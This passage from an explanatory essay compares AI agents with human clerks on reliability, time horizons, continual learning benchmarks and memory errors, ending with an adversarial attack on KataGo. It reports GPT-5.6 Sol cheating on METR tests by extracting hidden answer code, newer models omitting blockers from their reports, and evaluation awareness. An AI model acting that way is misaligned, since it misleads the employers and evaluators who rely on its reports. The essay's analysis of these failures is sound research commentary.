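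Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR (2026) regarded none of these figures as robust. For an employer, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because an agent that cheats has not done the work.

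### How short a task must be for 99% success

Few employers would accept a clerk who gets one invoice in five wrong, so the 80% horizon is still too lenient for much office work. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

One way around this is to estimate it from the 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is called a constant hazard, and it works like radioactive decay. One rationale is that a task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt. Twenty steps with a 95% success rate each give only a 36% chance of finishing. In Ord's model,

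success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

For 99% success, the ratio of the task's length (t) to the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (h) must be ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5, which is 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent that succeeds on half of 17.4-hour tasks would then reach 99% only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

The model also implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but in the table it is between a quarter and a tenth. The agents do worse on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

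success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction within weeks, and his *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard.

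Hamilton reads the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome early problems and then become steadier. METR's data can't confirm that, because they record whether each task succeeded but not when a failed attempt went wrong. Task length is also confounded with difficulty. If some tasks of every length are nearly impossible for an agent and others are easy, the combined results will look like a falling hazard even if each task's hazard is constant. Averaging fast and slow learners distorts human practice curves in much the same way.

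Larger and newer models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Because the human κ is lower, a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks but worse on very short ones.

The 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. The table below uses the horizons of Claude Mythos Preview. All three curves match its 50% horizon, and the last two also match its 80% horizon.

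| Curve | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/69 | 15 minutes |
| METR's curve | About 1/300 | 3.4 minutes |
| Weibull curve | About 1/630 | 1.7 minutes |

The last two can differ by much more when each is fitted separately to all of the data, and Ord gives an example in which they differ by a factor of 20. Hamilton found that the two fit METR's results about equally well, and estimated that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, while METR has 228. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A company that needs 99% success would learn more by running its own short tasks a few hundred times than by extrapolating from a 50% horizon.

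Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. METR recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the easy failures no longer stretched the fitted curve. People also fail trivial tasks, at a rate of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 according to research METR mentions.

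Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with treating every minute alike. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI agents than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

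### A release that reduced some errors and increased others

Horizons and average scores can also hide changes in the kinds of error an agent makes. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) compares the two new models with GPT-6 Astra. The three models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

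That omission could do more harm than a failure the agent reports. If an agent says it couldn't find the March invoices, somebody can send them, but if it delivers a summary without mentioning that they're missing, the reader has no reason to check. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so a change to the software around the model made up for much of what the new weights had made worse.

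GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to the system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). A model that recognizes a test may behave better there than in ordinary use, so some of the fall in improper actions may not carry over to customers. But a company that had come to rely on GPT-6 Astra to report missing files would still have had to start checking for them itself.

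## Agents working through a series of related jobs

The repeated runs described above measure how consistent an agent is, but they can't show whether it learns, because the agent starts every run with no record of the last one. In a new clerk's first month, by contrast, the invoices vary but come from the same suppliers and go into the same accounts, so a lesson from one often helps with the next. In 2026 several research groups built tests in which agents work through a series of related jobs like this. In most of these tests the model's weights stay fixed, so an agent can improve only through the text and files it carries from job to job.

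### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents on six series of jobs, 301 in all. The jobs in a series share a hidden structure that nobody explains to the agent and that a model could not have learned in training.

| Series | Jobs | What the agent could learn along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | How the tables are laid out and which units they use |
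| Fixing bugs in two software projects | 19 | Where the important code is and how to run the tests |
| Mapping radio channels from repeated scans | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow for each kind of product and city |
| Estimating survival with a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits matter, across studies that code them differently |
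| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three computer opponents |

The database holds Amazon product data for office products, electronics and musical instruments. The designers gave its columns obscure names and stored electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer scores 1 minus the share of those queries the agent used, so a right answer after three queries scores 0.8. An agent starting from scratch might need three queries to count the verified purchases of electronics, because it first has to find the right table and column, but an agent that remembers them from an earlier question needs only one.

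After question 20, the designers change the database, much as a company does when it moves to a new system. They add a column with updated prices for electronics but keep the old one. A query that worked before the change still runs and returns a plausible number, but that number is now wrong. The designers don't tell the agent about the change, which is the kind of drift that leads experienced doctors to make mistakes.

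### Normalized gain

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, since the later jobs may simply be easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system on the same jobs in two ways, once keeping its experience and once wiping it before every job. They then calculated

normalized gain = (average score with experience − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

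Normalized gain is the share of an agent's shortfall from the maximum score that experience removes. If the maximum is 1 and an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, the normalized gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. An agent that goes from 0.90 to 0.925 also gets 25%, because it could improve by only 0.10.

The measure is an average over the whole series, so it can't show whether the agent was still improving at the end. The database and bug-fixing scores also reward using fewer steps, so an agent could raise them without getting more answers right.

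### Where a curve appeared

The best of the 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its earlier jobs in context, had a normalized gain of 25.4%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. The online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, puts the same system at 24.1%, level with Claude Code running the same model. The leaderboard lists no newer models, so these results describe the models of spring 2026.

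The table below breaks down the 25.4%, using averages calculated from the published totals.

| Series | Without experience | With experience | Maximum | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio channels | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Disease survival | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
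| Poker | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

Furniture sales account for nearly half of the total, and the other five series average only 16%. The sales score had risen by the third job and stayed high. The radio scores climbed steadily as the agent filled in its map. On the database, experience mainly prevented complete failures, because without it the score often dropped to zero.

Performance on disease survival and poker stayed almost flat. Asawa and colleagues say bug fixing did too, although the totals show a 23% gain. They ran the version without experience only once per series, so an unlucky run of that version could have inflated the gain.

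When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played poker and kept notes in a notepad instead of the full history, its average winnings were 1.0 times the big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), down from 2.6 with no experience. This is surprising because the opponents follow fixed rules. One of them calls every bet, which a human player would probably notice within an evening.

Keeping the full history worked better than most of the systems designed to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, the full history gave a gain of 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for a notepad. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gave 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, matched the full history at 20.2%. Keeping the full history is practical here because these series are short. A year of a clerk's work would be far longer, so an agent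 would have to select or summarize what it kept.

More capable models did not necessarily learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 with its full history gained 19.5%, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

### Holding on to wrong beliefs, and dropping right ones

Agents often reached a wrong conclusion early in a series and kept it, even when told that their answers were incorrect. Asawa and colleagues saw this in the database series, for example. A clerk can do this too, but will usually start to doubt the conclusion after being told several times in a row that the answer is wrong.

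Some agents had the opposite problem and reacted too strongly to the latest result. One forecaster scored 0.945 in the sales series and decided that it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York. It changed its forecast to about 230 a year with no growth. The next score was 0.936, hardly different, but the agent concluded that it had underestimated demand and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years. The feedback was a single score for 75 forecasts, so the agent could learn little from it about bed frames.

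Other agents had the relevant experience but failed to use it. In the fifteenth disease study, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The study lacked the data to identify 28 of them. Earlier studies had included some of the missing variables, but the agent decided that the 28 groups didn't apply and gave them all the same estimate.

Asawa and colleagues also split each system's gain into the gain on the first job after conditions changed and the gain on later jobs, when the agent had some feedback on the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on those first jobs. It adapted to each new situation but carried little over from the previous one.

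### ContinualSkillBench

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on longer series, with 100 tasks in each of five domains (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics). The tasks ran from easy to hard so that later ones could reuse skills from earlier ones. After each task the agent received feedback from the grader and could write or revise "skills", which are instructions it saves for later. The control was the same agent doing the same tasks with its history and skills wiped each time.

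Working in sequence raised scores for 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain, on tasks where both versions produced a valid answer. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7 in mathematics, where the score fell from 0.660 to 0.652. GPT-5.3-Codex had both the largest gain, from 0.380 to 0.620 in healthcare, and the smallest, from 0.731 to 0.738 in office work. Changes of less than 0.01 could easily be chance. When all tasks are counted, working in sequence raised scores for 13 of the 15 combinations.

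The average score rose from about 0.46 to 0.54, a normalized gain of about 14% by the formula above. So experience helped quite reliably, but most of the shortfall remained.

Part of the large healthcare gain may come from learning what the grader wanted. On questions that require an exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% right to 86%. An agent is unlikely to gain that much medical knowledge over a few dozen questions, but it can learn the expected form of an answer from one or two corrections. This would not make the agent better at medicine, but it is still useful to an employer, since much of a new clerk's early progress also comes from learning how the office does things.

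Guan and colleagues then tested two of the models in three domains with the history and feedback but without the skill library. Agents averaged 0.585 without the library and 0.582 with it, compared with 0.469 for agents with no experience. Written skills helped with exact answers and fixed procedures, while the history alone was usually better for open-ended work. As in *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent got most of the benefit just from seeing its earlier work.

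### An exam with no control group

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is the closest to professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks, each made up of five assignments, called levels, for the same role. In one, a chip engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks security and finally writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failed.

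Seventeen combinations of model and agent software took the exam in two separate runs. In the first run, they could submit each level once. In the second, an agent that failed learned which category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work once. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. Sixteen of the 17 combinations did better in the second run, and the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

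The 47.7% figure counts levels that Claude Opus 5 never reached. In the second run, it reached 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286 of them, or 76%. To pass a level, the agent must meet every requirement, and there are 27 on average. The grader, itself an AI agent, agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its mistakes were independent, it would grade only about 42% of submissions without a mistake, though many mistakes would not change the overall verdict.

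In both runs of the exam, the agents kept their memories and skills throughout all 120 tasks, and there was no control run with those wiped. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a matched run that resets the agent before each task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey that includes a testing proposal, recommends the same kind of comparison.

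Without a control condition, the exam can still show how far agents get in long professional tasks, and that feedback and a second attempt together help. It can't show that work on task 1 made an agent better at task 100. It also can't separate the effect of feedback from that of a second attempt, since an agent with random errors will sometimes succeed on a second try without learning anything. Passing a level also opens the next one, so one successful revision can add several levels to the total.

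*EdgeBench* (2026) separates learning from extra attempts more cleanly. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six fresh two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs did better, so their progress was more than luck over many tries. But they also kept their unfinished work, so some of the advantage may come from not having to start over.

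The quality of feedback also matters. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had agents attempt the same 97 banking tasks four times, with a memory that stored lessons between attempts. Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded 1.6 times as often with the memory as without it when told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when also given the correct actions after a failure. All three authors work for a company that makes the memory system. Repeating a task after seeing the answer is much easier than applying a lesson to a new task, so the gains would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

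### Comparison with a human trainee

There are no published human results for the jobs in any of the three benchmarks, though Snorkel AI says it is helping to collect them for some of the series in *Continual Learning Bench*. The shapes of human and AI learning curves can therefore only be compared loosely. New drivers were still improving after three years, roughly as the power law of practice would predict. In the furniture series, the agent made most of its progress within three jobs and then leveled off. It may have been close to the best it could do there, but the poker and disease curves were flat despite plenty of room for improvement.

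Some other studies did test people and agents on the same tasks, mostly games and contests.

- **Unfamiliar games.** For *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), between 21 and 30 college students played each game. After a worse round, people set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, and agents 22%. Agents more often repeated a strategy that worked tolerably well. This comparison used the three best human players, which favors people, and the best agent still beat the best student in some games.
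- **Programming contests lasting days.** In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents made their largest gains early and then flattened, while human contestants kept improving. In one contest the ten best people eventually overtook both agents. Each contest is one long problem, so it resembles a single big project more than a series of jobs.
- **Group coordination.** *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that human groups reliably improved over repeated games. Groups of language models mostly stayed flat over ten games and sometimes got worse.

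Agents therefore seem to learn quickly at first and then stop improving sooner than people do. The evidence that they stop sooner is weaker, because the contestants were skilled volunteers, not trainees, and most of the job series were too short to show late improvement.

### Changing the weights during use

These agents may stop improving early because their weights never change. Some researchers have tried updating the weights while the agent works, which is closer to what practice does to a person.

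*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared this with keeping a history. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four settings: a software project, a set of file-management apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. Each agent made 16 scored attempts at a task, then learned from the results, sometimes over further unscored attempts, before going on to the next task.

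Two training methods changed the model's weights. Reinforcement learning made the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. In self-distillation, the model saw a successful attempt or the grader's feedback, and training moved its behavior without that help closer to what it would have done with it.

| What the agent carried forward | Success rate | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% | |
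| Weights changed by self-distillation | 27.1% | −2% |
| Weights changed by reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 12% |
| History of earlier successes | 49.4% | 29% |
| That history plus reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 32% |

History helped far more than either kind of weight change, and adding reinforcement learning to it helped only a little more. The results were closer on the financial database, which had the longest series (44 tasks), where reinforcement learning alone reached 33.1% and the same history alone reached 32.7%. Weight changes might catch up over longer series, but the evidence for this comes from only one setting.

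With a history to draw on, the agents stopped looking up information they already had. This saved time, but they also skipped checks that each new task still needed. On the database, they increasingly submitted answers without running any queries, and both right and wrong submissions became more common.

Reinforcement learning restored some of the checking. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. In one attempt, an agent with only a history asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. An agent with both a history and reinforcement learning asked for the correct $29.75 and read its requests back before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for the agent with only a history.

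The conditions behind these results are very different from office work. A company can't process the same invoice 16 times and grade every attempt automatically. The results also come from one small model, which may not be typical. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, on an adversarial instruction-following task, in which weight updates worked better than learning from context.

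Other methods make the change temporary. *ReTTT* (2026) writes an agent's experience into fast-changing weights that last for a single task, so they can help with a long job but carry nothing over to the next one. Longer-lasting changes bring back the problems that led developers to freeze weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that a company can find and delete a bad note, but that this is much harder to do with a bad lesson spread across the weights.

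## Agents that write down their own lessons

An agent's history soon grows too long to reread before every job, so many memory systems have the agent condense it. After a job, the agent writes a short lesson and saves it. It reads its saved lessons before the next job, then rewrites them afterwards based on what happened. Researchers call the condensing step consolidation, a term from the study of human memory.

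Rewriting lessons is risky because the agent works from the previous version of each lesson, not from the job itself. A mistake in one version can therefore pass into all the later ones, and by then the details that would have exposed it are gone.

### Failing puzzles it had already solved

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this loop on puzzles made of colored shapes on a grid. The model sees examples of a grid before and after a change, and has to write a program that makes the same change to new grids. One rule determines which shapes change, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and another determines how they change, such as by gaining a border or a new color.

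GPT-5.4 worked through 19 puzzles that it had already solved without any memory. It was given the correct solutions and updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 (53%) when it used its lessons. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved at least 18.

In one case, GPT-5.4 was left with a single lesson after ten rounds on 19 puzzles: treat the largest shape as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. It then tried a new puzzle whose rule was just to erase every shape of one color. It got all ten test grids right without the lesson, but with the lesson in memory it looked for a frame and got all ten wrong.

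The fall from 100% to 53% probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers chose the 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and some of those successes must have been luck. In ten repeat runs without memory, it solved 33 puzzles at least half the time. If it had reliably solved the original 19, its average on those 33 would have been at least 79%, but it was 58.5%. In ten repeats of the 19-puzzle test, it scored 55.8% with lessons updated one puzzle at a time and 70.0% with lessons written in one batch, so the batch method didn't stay near 100% either.

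The larger set gives a fairer comparison.

| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of lessons | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds of lessons | 38.5% | 20 |

The first round of lessons hardly changed the average, but it replaced many random errors with systematic ones. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each puzzle on some runs and failed most of the puzzles on others. With lessons, it failed 11 puzzles on all ten runs and solved the other 22 about 83% of the time.

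### Stronger models that improve and then decline

A stronger model might keep better notes if it had full control of its memory. Zhang and colleagues let four models freely inspect, revise and delete their lessons, with as much reasoning as each model allowed, and tested the models at intervals on 50 puzzles.

| Model | Without memory | Best score | After 400 steps | Change from start to finish |
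|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (step 32) | 68% | −10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (step 64) | 48% | +8 points |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (step 64) | 22% | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (step 128) | 18% | −10 points |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above where it started, although a caption in the paper describes every model as falling to or below its starting level.

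Each best score is the highest of several test results, so part of the rise and fall is chance. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its starting score. But GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell by 11 puzzles out of 50 after their peaks, a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain. A trial that stopped at step 64 would have measured two of the four models at their best and missed the later decline.

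The pattern also appeared outside the puzzles. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from eight shopping trips, but only 20% of the time with lessons from 128 trips, the same as with no memory. Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause, since padding the puzzle prompts with irrelevant text to about 790,000 tokens lowered performance by less than four percentage points.

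Zhang and colleagues also report that each of seven published memory systems fell from its peak score in at least one test. A final score can never be higher than the peak, which makes this weaker evidence of decline, but some of the falls were too large to dismiss. For example, with GPT-5.4-mini, the playbook system ACE lost 50 percentage points on tasks in simulated everyday apps.

### Three ways to spoil a lesson

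Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to three mistakes models make when they condense experience. A hypothetical agent that books invoices could make all three within a few weeks.

In early April, the agent receives an invoice dated 03/04 from a supplier in Munich and books it to March. A supervisor moves it to April, explaining that this supplier writes the day before the month. The next day, the agent books a Toronto supplier's invoice dated March 28 to March, and the supervisor moves it to April because the goods arrived in April. The reasons are unrelated, but both corrections moved a foreign invoice from March to April, so the agent combines them into one lesson: "Foreign invoices dated March may belong in April, depending on the date format and delivery."

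In the puzzle tests, models that had to summarize eight new examples at every step often grouped them wrongly, merging lessons from different kinds of puzzle. They could tell the kinds apart when they didn't have to summarize, but a model needed to see 568 examples before it had kept at least one of each of the six kinds.

At the next rewrite, the agent drops the conditions from its lesson and shortens it to "Book foreign invoices dated March to April." When a Madrid supplier sends a late copy of an invoice from March 14, for goods that arrived in March, the agent books it to April, a mistake it would not have made before it learned anything.

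Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss in ALFWorld, a simulated home where agents do six kinds of chore. GPT-5-nano, a small model, repeatedly rewrote a good set of lessons that GPT-5.4 had written. After 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 lessons began with an instruction to light everything with the desk lamp, which matters for only one kind of chore. A useful tip about cooling food was gone. An agent completed 22 of 48 chores with the rewritten lessons, compared with 41 with the original set and 19 with no memory.

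For the rest of April, almost all the foreign invoices come from Munich, and all of them belong to April. The agent rewrites its lesson again: "Invoices from Munich go to April." This works for the rest of the month but is wrong every time in May. This is overfitting, in which a lesson matches the cases the agent has seen but not the reason behind them. When the researchers fed a model puzzles of only one kind, its lessons kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

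They also varied which changes GPT-5.4 could make to its lessons when it updated them after every puzzle. The table shows its accuracy after 400 updates, along with two comparisons without lessons.

| What the agent carries forward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons it can rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons it can add to, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Lessons it can add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
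| Lessons it can add to, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Raw records of the solved puzzles | 76.6% |

Accuracy rose from 43% to 64% when the agent could add and delete lessons but not rewrite them. Among agents that could only add lessons, accuracy rose from 50% to 70% when they could not see the old lessons while writing new ones. Hiding the old lessons did not help when the agent updated its memory after every eight puzzles. The agent did worse with even the best set of lessons than with the raw records, because the first summary already leaves something out.

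### Errors that spread and rules that return

An agent can also pass on errors without summarizing anything. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that look up records of similar past jobs and use them as examples. The more a new job resembled an old one, the more the agent's answer resembled the old answer, whether or not the old answer was right. If the agent then saves its copied mistake, it has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar job, a problem the researchers call error propagation.

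One of their agents, which ran on the older model GPT-4o-mini, answered about 2,400 questions about hospital records. It started with 100 correct examples.

| What the agent saved | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% |
| Every answer | 13.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% |
| Answers that matched the known correct one | 38.9% |

Experience either made this agent slightly worse or more than doubled its accuracy, depending on who checked the records. A driving agent did worse with records approved by a language model (37.0%) than with no new records (40.5%), while records checked against the right answer raised its success rate to 50.9%. All the raw records in the puzzle tests above contained correct solutions, which must partly explain why they worked so well.

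Deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it either. Suppose the supervisor finds the rule about Munich invoices at the end of May and deletes it. The agent's records for May still contain many Munich invoices booked to April. When the agent next summarizes its records, it may infer the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. In error propagation, by contrast, the agent reuses a stored error directly. To prevent error reproduction, the supervisor would have to correct or remove the May bookings as well as the rule.

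The evidence that bad lessons lead agents to write more bad lessons is much thinner than the evidence for propagation. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as bad if agents that used it succeeded less often than agents that did not. They then traced which earlier lessons agents were using when they produced the records behind each new lesson. In most of the six settings they examined, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if any of those earlier lessons had been flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. But task difficulty could also explain this, because a lesson that agents use mainly on hard tasks will look bad, and so will any lesson they draw from those tasks. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

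They also tested how using wrong lessons affects an agent. On 30 tasks, the agent succeeded 23% of the time with no lessons, 40% with useful ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no lessons, it completed about five more tasks with useful lessons and about one fewer with wrong ones. The test was small, and it doesn't show what would happen if the agent went on to learn from its own mistakes.

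### Keeping the records and discarding the summaries

The simplest remedy is to keep raw records and let the agent read them. In the simulated home, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of chores with raw records of earlier successes and 52% with no memory. With three systems that condense experience into lessons, it completed 57% to 75%. On some other tasks, lessons worked as well as raw records or slightly better.

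An agent does not need to read all the records it accumulates. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent completed 96% of its chores when it looked up the five most relevant records, compared with 86% when it looked up one and 91% when it looked up ten.

Their own remedy keeps the records but makes the summaries temporary. Before each job, the agent finds records of similar jobs. It can use them as they are or write guidance for that job only, such as a plan drawn from successes or a list of warnings drawn from failures. It then discards the guidance and starts the next job from the records again.

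Across three open models and three simulated environments, agents with this system succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks, while agents with raw records alone averaged 53.5%. Agents with stored lessons averaged 49.0%, which was still better than the average of about 41% for agents with no memory, contrary to what the paper's title suggests.

Some of the system's lead may come from another feature, a program that learns which kind of guidance suits which job. A narrower test kept that feature and changed only whether the agent stored its guidance or discarded it. Discarding was better in all four comparisons. The difference was 28 percentage points for one model doing chores (54.7% against 26.7%) but only 3.3 for another (96.0% against 92.7%). Temporary guidance still affects what the agent does, and so what it records, which means an error could return through those records.

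### Testing a lesson before storing it

Throwing every lesson away also loses the good ones. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent states when the lesson applies, what it should do differently and what result to expect. It then tests the lesson on three sets of cases: ones where it should help, similar-looking ones where it might not apply, and ones the agent already handles correctly. If the lesson helps with the first set without doing much harm in the other two, the agent stores it. If the lesson fails only in identifiable circumstances, the agent gets one chance to narrow it. Otherwise, the agent rejects it.

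The rule that Munich invoices go to April would work for April's invoices but fail on the first one from February. The narrower rule that this supplier writes the day before the month would work for both.

With this procedure, 3.6% of the lessons agents stored were harmful, and the damage to tasks the agents could already do was 1.3%. Tang and colleagues also found that broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones, and that narrowing a harmful lesson could often fix it.

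Such tests need cases with known answers. A company could use last year's invoices if they were booked correctly, but similar cases would be harder to find for work that depends on judgment.

Having another model approve lessons takes fewer resources, but the results are mixed. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen an agent's lessons before saving them, the agent's success rate in the simulated store rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added screened lessons to their own system, which normally discards its guidance, the success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

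### What ReMe fixed and what it broke

*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes ReMe, a memory system that combines several of these ideas. The agent first attempts each training task eight times and draws lessons from its successes, its failures and the differences between them. Once in use, it adds lessons only from tasks it completes successfully. If it fails, it writes down what may have gone wrong and tries again, up to three times, keeping the lesson only if a retry works. After the agent has looked up a lesson for at least five tasks, it deletes the lesson if it succeeded at no more than half of them.

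In a test of 150 tasks that involve operating software tools over several turns, ReMe reduced the failures of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 62 to 47. These counts seem to cover tasks that the model failed on all four attempts. ReMe fixed 17 of the original failures but left the other 45, and it added two new ones. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose more modestly, from 40.3% to 45.2%.

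Most of that gain came before the agent went into use. With its training lessons frozen, it succeeded 44.5% of the time. Saving lessons from every job as it worked lowered this to 40.8%, which removed nearly all the benefit, while ReMe's selective updates raised it to 45.2%. Learning during use helped more in the simulated apps, where the success rate was 15.0% without memory, 17.1% with frozen lessons and 24.7% with ReMe's updates.

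ReMe adds and deletes stored lessons but does not rewrite them, and when it adapts a lesson to a job, the change applies only to that job. This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found, though they did not test ReMe. Also, 150 tasks may be too few to show a slow decline.

### Wrong habits in people

People turn bad rules into habits too, as the technician in Reason's wiring example did. Human memory also condenses experience and loses detail. Zhang and colleagues compare their agents' rewriting to how a story changes with repeated retelling.

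A bad habit is easier to find in an agent's notes than in a person. A supervisor can read everything the agent has written, see that the Munich rule is wrong and delete it within a minute. A clerk may not know that they are following a rule. But a clerk who hears why the rule is wrong will probably realize that their own bookings in May were wrong too, whereas the agent may treat those bookings as evidence for the rule unless somebody corrects them.

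## Go programs with a weakness that more training did not remove

Programs that play the board game Go practice under far better conditions than an agent booking invoices. They can play millions of games, every game ends with a clear result, and the rules never change. If practice alone removed errors, these programs should have hardly any left.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

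### Millions of games against itself

The strongest Go programs learn through self-play, the method behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program plays both sides of the game and searches through possible continuations before each move, so it usually finds a better move than the network alone would suggest. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search chose and to predict who won, and the improved network plays the next batch of games. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the result as a natural curriculum from easy examples to hard ones.

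AlphaZero needed millions of these games to surpass people, according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000.

### Losing to a ring of captured stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

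An earlier attacker had won by tricking KataGo into passing its turn too soon, which ended the game. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the training. The new attacker found a different method:

1. It places a small group of stones where KataGo can surround them.
2. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones link up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
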